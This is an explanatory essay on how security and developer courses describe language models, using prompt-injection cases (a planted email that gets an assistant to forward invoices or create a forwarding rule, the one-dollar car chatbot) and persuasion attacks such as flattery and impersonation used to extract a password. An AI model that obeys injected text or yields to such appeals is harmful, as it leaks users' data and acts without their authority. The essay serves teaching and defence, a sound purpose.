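# How security and developer courses explain language models

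## Three ways of explaining a language model

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, and companies now build them into customer-service chats, coding tools and office software. Courses, workshops and certifications teach security staff and developers how to protect these applications. The writer of such a course has to explain what a language model is or assume an answer, and students will use that answer to judge what could go wrong.

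Suppose an assistant can read and send a person's email. A stranger's message includes a line near the bottom asking for the last ten invoices to be sent to an outside address, and the assistant sends them. The software view is that a language model is a program component with inputs, outputs, permissions and fixable bugs. On this view, untrusted input reached a privileged function without being checked. The prediction view is that the model is a system that has learned from data to produce likely continuations of text. On this view, the stranger's request made a command to forward the invoices a likely continuation. The agent view is that the model pursues goals, chooses means and reacts to obstacles. On this view, the assistant adopted the stranger's request as a goal and found a way to carry it out.

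These accounts lead people to expect different results from the same fix, though all three could be right about the same product. Suppose the developer blocks mail to outside addresses. Someone with the software view will expect the leak to stop, provided the block has no gaps. Someone with the prediction view will agree about the mail, but will expect the next strange message to trigger other unwanted text, perhaps a false report that the invoices were sent. Someone with the agent view will wonder whether the assistant might put the invoices in a calendar invitation instead.

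A mental model is a person's picture of how something behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. The software, prediction and agent views are all mental models, so it is useful to ask how accurate each one's predictions are and where they fail.

### Dennett's stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do.

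Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopeless for predicting a computer's chess move, because a computer has too many parts to keep track of, but Dennett held that only the physical stance can be used to predict a breakdown, such as a machine failing to answer because it isn't plugged in. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and relies on what each part is for. A typist who has never opened the typewriter knows that a bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin, and will be right as long as nothing malfunctions. Someone taking the intentional stance attributes goals and information to the machine and works out what the most rational move would be. Dennett thought this was a human player's best hope against the strongest chess programs of the day, which had become too complex for even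 their designers to follow. It is also the most precarious stance, because it assumes that the program is well designed, and any weakness in the program can make the prediction wrong.

Dennett thought people could adopt the intentional stance without settling whether the computer really has beliefs. "The decision to adopt the strategy is pragmatic," he wrote, and one person can switch freely, taking the intentional stance when competing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

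Dennett's stances match the three views only roughly. The agent view is close to the intentional stance, but people who hold it often mean that the model really has goals, which is not part of Dennett's definition. They also need not expect the model to act rationally. The software view is close to the design stance. It works well for the parts of an application that engineers wrote, such as the login page or the check on who may send mail. It works less well for the model, because training produced the model's inner parts and nobody wrote each one for a specific task.

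The prediction view is the hardest of the three to place in Dennett's scheme. Producing likely text is a function, which would put the view under the design stance, at a high level of abstraction. But when Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment around Dennett's scheme in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, they put an account of how models generate text under the physical stance. Dennett's scheme is most useful here as a reminder that each way of predicting rests on an assumption and fails where that assumption doesn't hold.

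### From scores to text

In the prediction view, a model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a short formula turns the scores into probabilities, written p(next token | preceding tokens). A program then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the calculation runs again. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for managers and students, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress how much the preceding tokens can include: the developer's instructions, the user's message, documents the application has fetched, the results of earlier actions, and whatever the model has already written in its current answer.

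Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities become about 87%, 12% and 2% (they add up to 101% because of rounding). Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so in practice software picks the highest-scoring token every time.

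Suppose the lowest-scoring of the three tokens begins a command to forward the invoices. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts its chance from 9% to about 1.6%. This is a real improvement, but an assistant that handles thousands of such messages would still leak some invoices. If the stranger has found a wording that gives forwarding the highest score, lowering the temperature makes the leak more likely, because it makes the model choose its top-scoring token more often without affecting whether that token is a good choice.

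The scores come from two rounds of training. In the first, developers set the model's internal numbers by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In the second, called post-training, they adjust those numbers so that the model follows instructions, refuses some requests and completes tasks. They do this with sample answers, ratings of answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. After post-training, "likely" means something closer to "likely given what post-training rewarded" than "likely to appear on the web", which descriptions of these systems as autocomplete tend to leave out. The model produces a refusal one token at a time, like any other answer. Refusing is a strong tendency, but people can sometimes talk a model out of it.

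### Instructions, data and the loop

Developers steer a model with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives as text before the user's message. Post-training teaches the model to give those instructions priority, but they arrive in the same input as all other text. This makes prompt injection possible, where a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. An attacker can type the text into a chat or, in indirect prompt injection, plant it in a web page or document that the model will later read. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives an example of each and lists assistants with access to email, files and calendars among the systems at risk.

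*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the fullest argument that this flaw differs from older ones. In SQL injection, an old attack, someone types database commands into a web form, for example, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database so that it can never run as a command. David C argues that a language model offers no place to apply such a protection. If an applicant hides the words "approve this CV" in a CV, and a recruiter's system pastes that CV into a prompt, the model receives one run of text in which "there is only ever 'next token'". He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

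The argument supports that conclusion, including its hedge. It rules out the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives. Only measurement can show how often a well-trained model will follow an injected instruction, because a model without a built-in boundary may still have learned one that holds nearly all the time.

Injection matters most once the model can act. An AI agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools and run in a loop. The model writes text in an agreed format, such as the name of a tool and the details the tool needs. An ordinary program reads that text, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes again. In the email assistant, the model writes a line that names the sending tool, and a program sends the email. A developer can put a permission check in that program, so the software view still applies even to systems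 that look autonomous. The term "AI agent" describes how the model is connected to tools, and a person can use it for the assistant without holding the agent view.

The loop also magnifies small differences. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data-analysis agent that queries a database for customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. In a chat, the extra word would pass as a change of phrasing, but in the query it changes which customers are returned, and every later step uses that result.

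### Repeatable, predictable, correct

A developer who sets the temperature to zero to make a system "reliable" may want it to be repeatable, predictable, or correct. A repeatable system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A system is predictable if someone who has watched it handle a hundred messages can tell what it will do with the next one. A system can have some of these properties without the others. A cryptographic hash function is repeatable, but nobody can guess its output for an input they haven't tried. A clock that is always exactly an hour slow is both repeatable and predictable, but it shows the wrong time.

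Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built the distinction into their scoring. They ran each task several times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but consistency stayed modest even in the newest models. Many of the models were also sensitive to rewording that didn't change the task's meaning, which is about the mildest way an input can be new.

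The vocabulary can confuse a reader who moves between sources. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses "predictability" for whether a system is right when it is confident, and "robustness" for how paraphrases and changed formats affect it. A course that promises predictable behaviour might therefore mean any of several things.

People also mistake agreement for accuracy. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 participants sometimes one GPT-4 answer to a question and sometimes ten. They suspected that seeing only one answer leads people to think the model has one definite reply. They found no statistically significant effect on trust, which is unsurprising with so few people, but in interviews some participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign that the answers were right. A puzzle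 from the study shows why that is risky. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The correct answer is Clarissa, but in one set of ten, eight answers began by naming Keira.

### Why temperature zero still varies

On most commercial services, the same prompt can produce different outputs even when the model always picks the top-scoring token, so random sampling does not cause the variation.

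Computers round when they add. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The order of addition can therefore slightly change a model's scores, which are computed with a vast number of additions. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds. When two tokens are almost tied for first place, a difference in the last digits can swap them. The text then continues from a different word, and the rest of it may be very different.

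*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the effect to this cause. The company's researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, the rewritten arithmetic increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

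Later measurements agree. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model through 32,640 token choices, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed 62 times, or 0.19%, always where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the changes. Small differences per token accumulate over a long answer. On school maths problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions, and 38.1% still differed after training that widened the gap between the leading scores. With texts of 512 tokens the effect disappeared at all three batch sizes tested, but with texts of 384 tokens it appeared at two of them, so a developer who tested only at 512 would wrongly conclude that the system was perfectly repeatable.

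Customers see more variation from some services than from others. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs roughly a quarter of the time, and the open model llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time.

All of this is an engineering problem with a known fix, and it doesn't prove that language models are inherently random. Hydari and Iqbal point out that even deliberate sampling is repeatable if one fixes the starting value of the random-number generator along with everything else. Perfect repeatability would help an investigator replay an incident, but it would do much less to prevent one, since an email assistant hardly ever sees the same inbox twice and an attacker can try new wordings. There are around 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of just twenty tokens, and if one of them works as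 an attack on a perfectly repeatable model, it will work every time.

### What "it predicts text" leaves open

The prediction view describes how a language model produces output. It doesn't limit the computation that goes into choosing each token, and predicting a text well can require working out where the text is going. So the fact that a model only predicts the next word doesn't show that it cannot plan or that there must be a low ceiling on what it can do, though many people find that inference natural.

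*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examines a small, clear case of planning. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "a" or "an" before it reaches the noun, and "an" is right only if the noun will be "accountant". The researchers call this planning only if the model has an internal representation of the later word that causes it to write both that word and earlier words that fit. Being able to detect the later word in the model's internal activity is not enough, because the model might not use that information.

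In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model, researchers found activity representing "accountant" before the model had chosen between "a" and "an". Switching that activity off made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the activity by five made "an" much more likely. The two smallest versions they tested always wrote "a". However, when the same models completed rhyming couplets, they often settled on a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Earlier researchers had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did shape its lines this way. The models in the newer study are small by the standards of late 2026, so the couplet results are weak evidence of what the largest models do.

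A model that predicts text can still help with advanced mathematics. In November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had stood since 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), written in the first days after the release, describes the proof's unusual form as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose members work with that language, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude produces its text token by token like any other language model. Students who learn that such systems "just predict text" have been told something true, but they would be wrong to conclude that a model could never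 find a subtle flaw in a company's network.

None of this shows that the agent view is correct. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is planned as the next word is much simpler than pursuing a goal through a day's work against obstacles, and a proof produced with a mathematician's guidance does not show what a model would do with an inbox and no supervision. Claims about how a model would act in such situations need evidence about its behaviour, and a description of how it produces output can neither supply that evidence nor rule it out.

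In practice people mix the views, often within a page. David C explains prompt injection with the prediction view, then calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. His main defence is pure software, with safeguards outside the model that limit what the application can do, such as keeping privileged tools out of reach while the assistant processes mail from strangers. Dennett would see nothing wrong with this switching, but it means a course's definition of a language model may be a poor guide to what its students practise or later build. To find out what a course teaches, one has to check how it describes the model, what its exercises assume about the model, and which defence it recommends, though a syllabus cannot show what students actually learn.

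## PortSwigger's web security lessons: the model as part of a website

PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a set of free online lessons, is the clearest example of a course built on the software view. The company makes Burp Suite, a program for testing website security. The lessons suit people who already do that work, because the text mentions several older web attacks without explaining them. That text dates from September 2025 or earlier. In May 2026 PortSwigger still offered the course under the same main headings, divided into 17 steps.

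The course defines large language models as AI algorithms that take in a user's text and "create plausible responses by predicting sequences of words". The later material hardly uses this prediction view. The main exception is a single step on getting a model to leak its training data. The student supplies text that comes just before a secret, such as the first part of an error message, and the model may continue into the secret. This attack relies on the model continuing text, but most of the others would make sense against any program that turns a customer's requests into commands.

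### A component that can reach things

PortSwigger compares attacks on language models to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a website's server to send a request to somewhere the attacker cannot reach. PortSwigger's *Server-side request forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of a shop whose server looks up stock levels at whatever address the customer's browser supplies. An attacker can substitute the address of the shop's admin page, which opens because the request comes from the shop's own machine. Similarly, strangers can talk to a language model on a website, and the model can reach data and functions that they can't.

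The comparison leads to a method in which the tester lists the model's inputs, works out which data and APIs it can reach, and then tries ordinary web attacks on those APIs. An API is a set of functions that one program offers to another, such as looking up or cancelling an order. The tester can ask the model which APIs it can reach. If it doesn't answer, PortSwigger suggests giving it misleading context, such as a false claim of authority. False claims of authority also work on badly written software, but there a programmer can find and remove the line of code that accepts them.

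The practical exercises use familiar bugs that a developer could fix without changing the model. In the first PortSwigger lab, the model has access to a debugging function that will run any database command, and the student uses it to delete a customer's account. The security organisation OWASP would call this fault excessive agency. In another lab, a flaw in one of the functions lets an attacker run commands on the server. In a third, the site puts the model's answers into a web page without making them safe first, so text planted by an attacker can run as code in another customer's browser.

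The labs use a live model, and PortSwigger warns that it can't guarantee its solutions will work because of "the unpredictable nature of LLM responses". Students may have to reword a request or try again. Testers also learn very little from a single refusal, because the same attack may succeed on another try. An attack that fails on an ordinary web form, by contrast, will usually fail again if repeated exactly.

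### Who was allowed to forward the email

One dialogue in the lessons resembles the earlier example of the leaked invoices. Carlos asks an assistant to summarise his latest email. The assistant calls a function that fetches the email, which contains a request to forward all of Carlos's mail to Peter. The assistant then calls a second function to create a forwarding rule.

Carlos may read his own mail and create forwarding rules for it, while the sender may only send him mail. PortSwigger doesn't say whose authority the assistant uses, but an assistant for Carlos's mailbox would normally use his. So the first function correctly returned his email, and the second received a request made with his authority. Both requests would pass a check of who was asking. The failure happens between the two calls, when the model turns a sentence in the email into a command that Carlos never gave.

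Server-side request forgery is therefore not a perfect comparison. The shop could have protected its admin page by requiring a login from everyone, including its own server, but requiring Carlos's login would not have protected Carlos. A newer PortSwigger topic, *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, covers tools that use a language model to look for flaws in websites. It offers a better comparison, cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page gets a logged-in user's browser to send a request the user didn't intend. In one of the topic's labs, the scanner holds Carlos's login details, and the student, who has only an ordinary account, has to get the scanner to delete Carlos.

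### Defences that don't depend on the model

PortSwigger tells developers to treat every API the model can call as if it were open to the public, and so to require authentication for every call. The application behind the API should decide what to allow, and developers should not expect "the model to self-police". They should give the model only data that their least privileged user may see, because it could reveal anything it is given. They should not rely on prompts to block attacks, since an attacker can usually get around an instruction such as "don't use these APIs" with a cleverly worded message.

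This advice holds whichever view of the model is true. On the software view, it is the standard rule for any program that strangers can influence. On the prediction view, a forbidden call always has some chance of appearing in the model's output, but it has no effect if the application blocks it. On the agent view, even a model determined to read another customer's orders can't do so if the database denies it access. A model also can't reveal a secret it was never given. A developer who takes the agent view also has reason to look for other routes to the same result, such as forwarding Carlos's emails one at a time instead of creating a rule.

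PortSwigger's own material supports this. In the scanner topic, the company credits the model with "autonomous reasoning", which is much closer to the agent view, but it still gives the same advice, which is to enforce access controls in the application and assume that an attacker may take over the model's reasoning.

Carlos's case needs more than authentication. Developers could withhold the forwarding function whenever the assistant is reading mail from strangers, as David C recommends, or have the assistant ask Carlos before creating the rule. PortSwigger recommends such a confirmation step, and says only that privilege control can reduce indirect prompt injection "to some extent". But Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that checking each of an email assistant's actions is much harder over a voice interface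 than on a desktop screen. Even a careful user could approve a reply without noticing that it contains stolen data encoded in invisible characters.

### Where the software view strains

The lessons explain the model's own behaviour less well. PortSwigger writes that a correctly integrated model can "understand" that it should ignore instructions in a web page or email. It then describes how an attacker can get round this by disguising the planted text as a system message or by adding a fake reply from the user. PortSwigger's quotation marks around "understand" signal that the word isn't literal, but the lessons don't explain the behaviour any further, and "integrated correctly" makes it sound like a setting that a developer can switch on. The prediction view explains it better, as a tendency that the model acquires in post-training and that text imitating a trusted source can weaken.

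In its scanner topic, PortSwigger tells students that a bare instruction is less likely to work than one that seems to come from a trusted person or that warns of harm if the model doesn't comply. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. Students who thought of the model only as a component with inputs and permissions would have no reason to expect this.

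Another weak point in the lessons is a passing remark that input validation rules partly control what users can type to a model. These rules work well on a web form, where a date field can reject anything that isn't a date, but a chat box has to accept any sentence. Rules can limit the sentence's length, but they can't reliably tell a question from an attack, and David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword them endlessly. Checking the model's output is much more useful. If a site converts the special characters in an answer before displaying it, the browser will show any code as plain text, whatever led the model to write it.

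PortSwigger also classes training-data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, as a type of indirect prompt injection. This is reasonable from the software view, since in both cases an outsider's text reaches the model through a source that nobody checked. But David C defines prompt injection as a problem with untrusted content inside a prompt, and the difference matters when cleaning up after an attack. A malicious email affects the model only when it is in the prompt. Investigators can find it in a log of the model's inputs, and deleting it keeps it out of later conversations. Poisoned training data changes the model's internal numbers, so it can affect every user without leaving suspicious text in the log, and deleting the original document doesn't fix a model that has already learned from it.

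The section on leaked training data has a similar problem. PortSwigger writes that sensitive data can get into a training set if the model doesn't filter its output properly. An output filter might stop a secret from reaching a user, but it can't remove the secret from data the model has already learned from.

### How far the SQL comparison goes

Many web security specialists compare prompt injection to SQL injection. A lecturer at UT Austin also groups the two together as an "old bug class", in slides that cite work from 2026. The *Web LLM attacks* lessons mention SQL injection only as something an attacker might carry out through the model.

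How SQL injection works, and how programmers stop it, shows what the comparison gets right. CS 161's *SQL Injection*, a chapter from a university computer security textbook, uses the example of a site that looks up course ratings. The site pastes the visitor's text between quotation marks to make a database command:

`SELECT rating FROM evals WHERE course = 'cs61a'`

A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the quoted text early, and the database may then read the rest of what they typed as a command. The site could mark such characters as harmless before using them, but this is easy to get wrong. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with a gap in it:

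`SELECT rating FROM evals WHERE course = ?`

The database works out what this command does before it puts the visitor's text in the gap. If the text contains another command, the database doesn't run it and instead searches for a course with that text as its name. CS 161 adds that programmers can find every database call by searching their code, so they can convert them all.

A language model does not process its instructions separately from its data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) attribute this to grammar in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. SQL's grammar lets a program tell commands from values in a query, but natural language has no grammar that separates orders from information in this way. Labels that mark an email as data make attacks harder, as David C agrees, but the model processes those labels as just more text.

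Repeating an attack doesn't improve its chances against a properly parameterised query, but it did against Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Narisetty and colleagues report that attackers who planted text for coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

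David C calls the SQL comparison dangerous because someone who expects an equivalent fix may buy a product that promises to stop prompt injection and then consider the problem solved. He would rather people planned for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, which is close to PortSwigger's rule about treating APIs as public. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need to refine their attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time SQL was a core part of many websites. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted by Fortune (2025).

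The comparison is accurate about the cause, since in both attacks untrusted text arrives through the same channel as commands. But it is misleading about how to prevent the attacks, at least for anyone who looks for a fix inside the model.

### Rebuilding the boundary outside the model

The program around a model can restore part of the missing separation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that share a principle: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In one design, the model writes a plan from the user's request before it sees any outside data. Carlos's plan would be to fetch his latest email, summarise it and show him the summary. An ordinary program carries out only those steps, so the email's request for a forwarding rule can't add another. The plan is like the command in a parameterised query, which is fixed before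 the data is inserted, and the email is like the data.

The email can still affect what goes into the gap. If Carlos asks the assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, malicious text in a calendar entry can't add a second email, but it can change the contents of the first. A system called CaMeL partly addresses this. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model writes the plan as a short program, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, then checks the labels before every tool call. It could therefore refuse to put a private invoice in a message to a stranger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines systems of several agents, where malicious text from a database can pass from one agent to the next.

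These designs can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a start-up that builds security tools of this kind, report that none of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. They ran their own test of another system, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. With a small open model, Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from about 45% to 27%. An attack tailored to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though the researchers admit it may have been weak. Other researchers had already tried tailored attacks on twelve defences that rely on training the model or detecting malicious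 text, and had beaten most of them more than 90% of the time.

Fixed plans work less well when an agent has to react to what it finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied them to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear there. Its plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could also make the agent follow the wrong branch of its plan. For example, the agent could click an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice because its plan included a step for dismissing such notices.

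Researchers disagree about how much an email assistant would lose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect it to lose little, because the contents of an email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. Narisetty and colleagues point to an ordinary request where the contents do determine the actions, in which the user asks the assistant to read an email and, if it proposes a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. A plan can include that condition, but then the sender decides whether the event appears and what it says. If Carlos asks the assistant to do whatever his accountant's email requests, the assistant can plan almost nothing until it has read the email.

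Even a simple summary isn't completely safe. A fixed plan would stop the email from creating a forwarding rule, but the email could still make the model write a false summary, perhaps one telling Carlos that his bank wants him to ring a certain number. A permission check wouldn't catch this either, because Carlos did ask for a summary. The CaMeL paper explicitly leaves this kind of attack out of scope.

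## Microsoft's red-teaming course: text prediction and persuasion

Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101*, a free series of ten videos released in July 2025, devotes a whole episode to word prediction, which PortSwigger's lessons mention but make little use of. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker or a careless user would. The main presenters, Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez, have worked on Microsoft's AI red team, which tests the company's AI products and evaluates OpenAI's models before release. They based the series on a course they taught at the Black Hat security conference and intend it for security staff, machine-learning engineers and anyone curious. The series comes with twelve practical exercises, which Microsoft published as *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs*.

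Viewers learn in episode 2 that a language model predicts text. By episode 5 they are learning to flatter it.

### Supercharged autocomplete

In the second of Microsoft's videos, Minnich says generative models produce new outputs by sampling from patterns in their training data. She suggests thinking of one as "a supercharged autocomplete" that can write essays, legal memos or working code, and adds that these models "aren't exactly thinking".

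Minnich then goes through the stages of training. A model picks up any bias, misinformation or harmful material in the text it learns to predict. She says that refusals can seem brittle because developers add them late, in post-training, and that small changes in wording, tone or context can break them. Her team looks for these failures just before release, the developers patch what it finds, and the team tests the model again.

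This comparison with autocomplete is better than most because it includes post-training. It also correctly leads students to expect that a model may refuse one wording of a request and accept another. But the fact that models learn to refuse late in training can't be the whole reason their refusals are brittle. Models also learn to follow instructions in post-training, and that habit is strong enough that most of the attacks in the series rely on it. A better explanation is probably that the tendency to refuse competes with the tendency to help, and that developers can train a model on only a sample of the ways someone might ask. Minnich also says that fine-tuning trains "the top layers" of the model, which makes safety training sound superficial, but developers often adjust the whole model.

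The episode's comparison with the brain is less useful. Minnich says that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, while the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. This makes GPT-3 sound twice the size of a brain. But parameters are adjustable weights, so they are more like synapses, the connections between neurons, than like neurons themselves. According to *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity*, the brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses. Even one hundred trillion would be more than 500 times the number of parameters in GPT-3. The neuron count is also less certain than it sounds. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that nobody can properly justify the usual figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion.

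Comparing parameters with synapses wouldn't show how capable a model is either. A synapse is a living structure that does much more than store a number, and some recent models outperform GPT-3 with a fraction of its parameters. Students who hear that a model isn't exactly thinking, but has twice as many parts as a brain, get conflicting hints.

### One sequence of tokens

Episodes 3 and 4 explain direct and indirect prompt injection much as David C does. The application joins everything it passes to the model into one sequence of tokens, and Minnich says the model has no built-in way to detect where one part ends and the next begins.

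She is right about the single sequence, but applications usually label which text came from the system, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models use these labels but also infer the speaker from the style of the text, and that style has more influence when the two conflict.

In ordinary training conversations, text labelled as the user's also reads like a user's, so a measurement of the label's effect would also pick up the effect of the writing style. To separate the two, the researchers took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different role labels. They then trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to tell which label was present. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers found that when injected text imitated another role, the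 model represented it internally as coming from that role and gave it that role's privileges.

So marks of origin do reach the model, but they are unreliable. In episode 7, Lopez teaches a family of defences called spotlighting, which would not help if models ignored such marks. The developer puts symbols around an untrusted document, inserts a symbol between all its words, or encodes the whole document, and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside it. Lopez says that attackers can get round the first two methods, and that the third needs a model that can decode the text. The role-confusion results suggest that encoding might work better because it hides the document's style, at least until the model decodes it.

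Spotlighting still depends on the model following instructions in its prompt, which PortSwigger warns developers not to rely on. Episode 7 is the only one about defence, and Lopez doesn't discuss limiting what the email assistant is allowed to do. Elsewhere in the series, Minnich tells viewers never to put confidential data in a system prompt, because attackers can usually extract it, and says red teamers have to examine the full system as well as the model.

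### The one-dollar car

Minnich's main example of direct prompt injection is a chatbot that a car dealership put on its website in 2023. A visitor told the chatbot to agree with everything and call every reply a legally binding offer, then asked for a new SUV for one dollar. The chatbot agreed. Minnich says that the dealership was in Quebec and that, after screenshots spread, it had to shut the chatbot down and publicly distance itself from the replies.

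News reports confirm the exchange. The dealership was Chevrolet of Watsonville, which VentureBeat places an hour south of San Jose, California. The visitor was Chris Bakke, a technology executive, and the car normally started at $58,195. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, shut it down, but Upworthy's *Prankster tricks a GM chatbot* (2023) credits the dealership.

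The dealership appears to have done little to distance itself publicly from the episode. A salesperson told Business Insider only that staff knew of some strange activity on the website, and the manager didn't reply to VentureBeat. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, came closest, calling the episode a reminder of "the importance of human intelligence and analysis", as quoted by Upworthy. Fullpath told Gizmodo that people with time on their hands can prank any chatbot, and that it had just released an update to ban those who tried. Nobody got a car, since the offer wasn't legally binding.

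The wrong location doesn't harm the lesson, but the series also leaves out how often the chatbot refused. Minnich says that the model treated the visitor's message as part of its instructions and "followed along", which makes it sound as if anyone could have got the same result on the first try. The Autopian reported more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chatbot in one weekend. Aharon Horwitz, Fullpath's chief executive, told Business Insider that people had been "at it for hours" and that failures far outnumbered the successes that went viral. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Business Insider's reporter read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often rejected silly requests. On the prediction view, we would expect a system to usually refuse and occasionally give way.

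The lack of boundaries between texts also explains this case poorly. Bakke typed his instructions into the customer's chat window, and customers may give some instructions, such as to list the SUVs in stock, but not others. Even if every word had been correctly labelled with its author, the model would still have needed to apply the rule that customers don't set prices. Reliable labels would help more with indirect injection, because an assistant shouldn't follow any instructions in an email it has been asked to summarise. Minnich comes closer to explaining the case when she says that models learn to follow instructions without understanding intent.

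She also points out that the chatbot had no connection to a payment system, so the dealership lost no money. That limit worked regardless of how easily people could persuade the model.

### Flattery, pleading and borrowed authority

In episode 5, Minnich explains why a model might give a password to someone who claims a professional need for it. She says the model "doesn't have true concepts of trust or authority" and has simply learned to follow instructions, especially ones that sound urgent or well-intentioned. She then tells viewers to think of the technique as "social engineering for a language model". Her list of appeals includes guilt, threats, pleading, disappointment, encouragement, flattery, storytelling, impersonation and a shared purpose. The first of Microsoft's labs also asks students to use social engineering.

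The presenters continue to use the new vocabulary. Minnich ends the episode by promising that the next will show how attackers "build trust" with the system over a longer conversation, although she has just said that it has no real concept of trust. In episode 10, one language model writes appeals to another, and the presenters describe the first as persuasive and creative.

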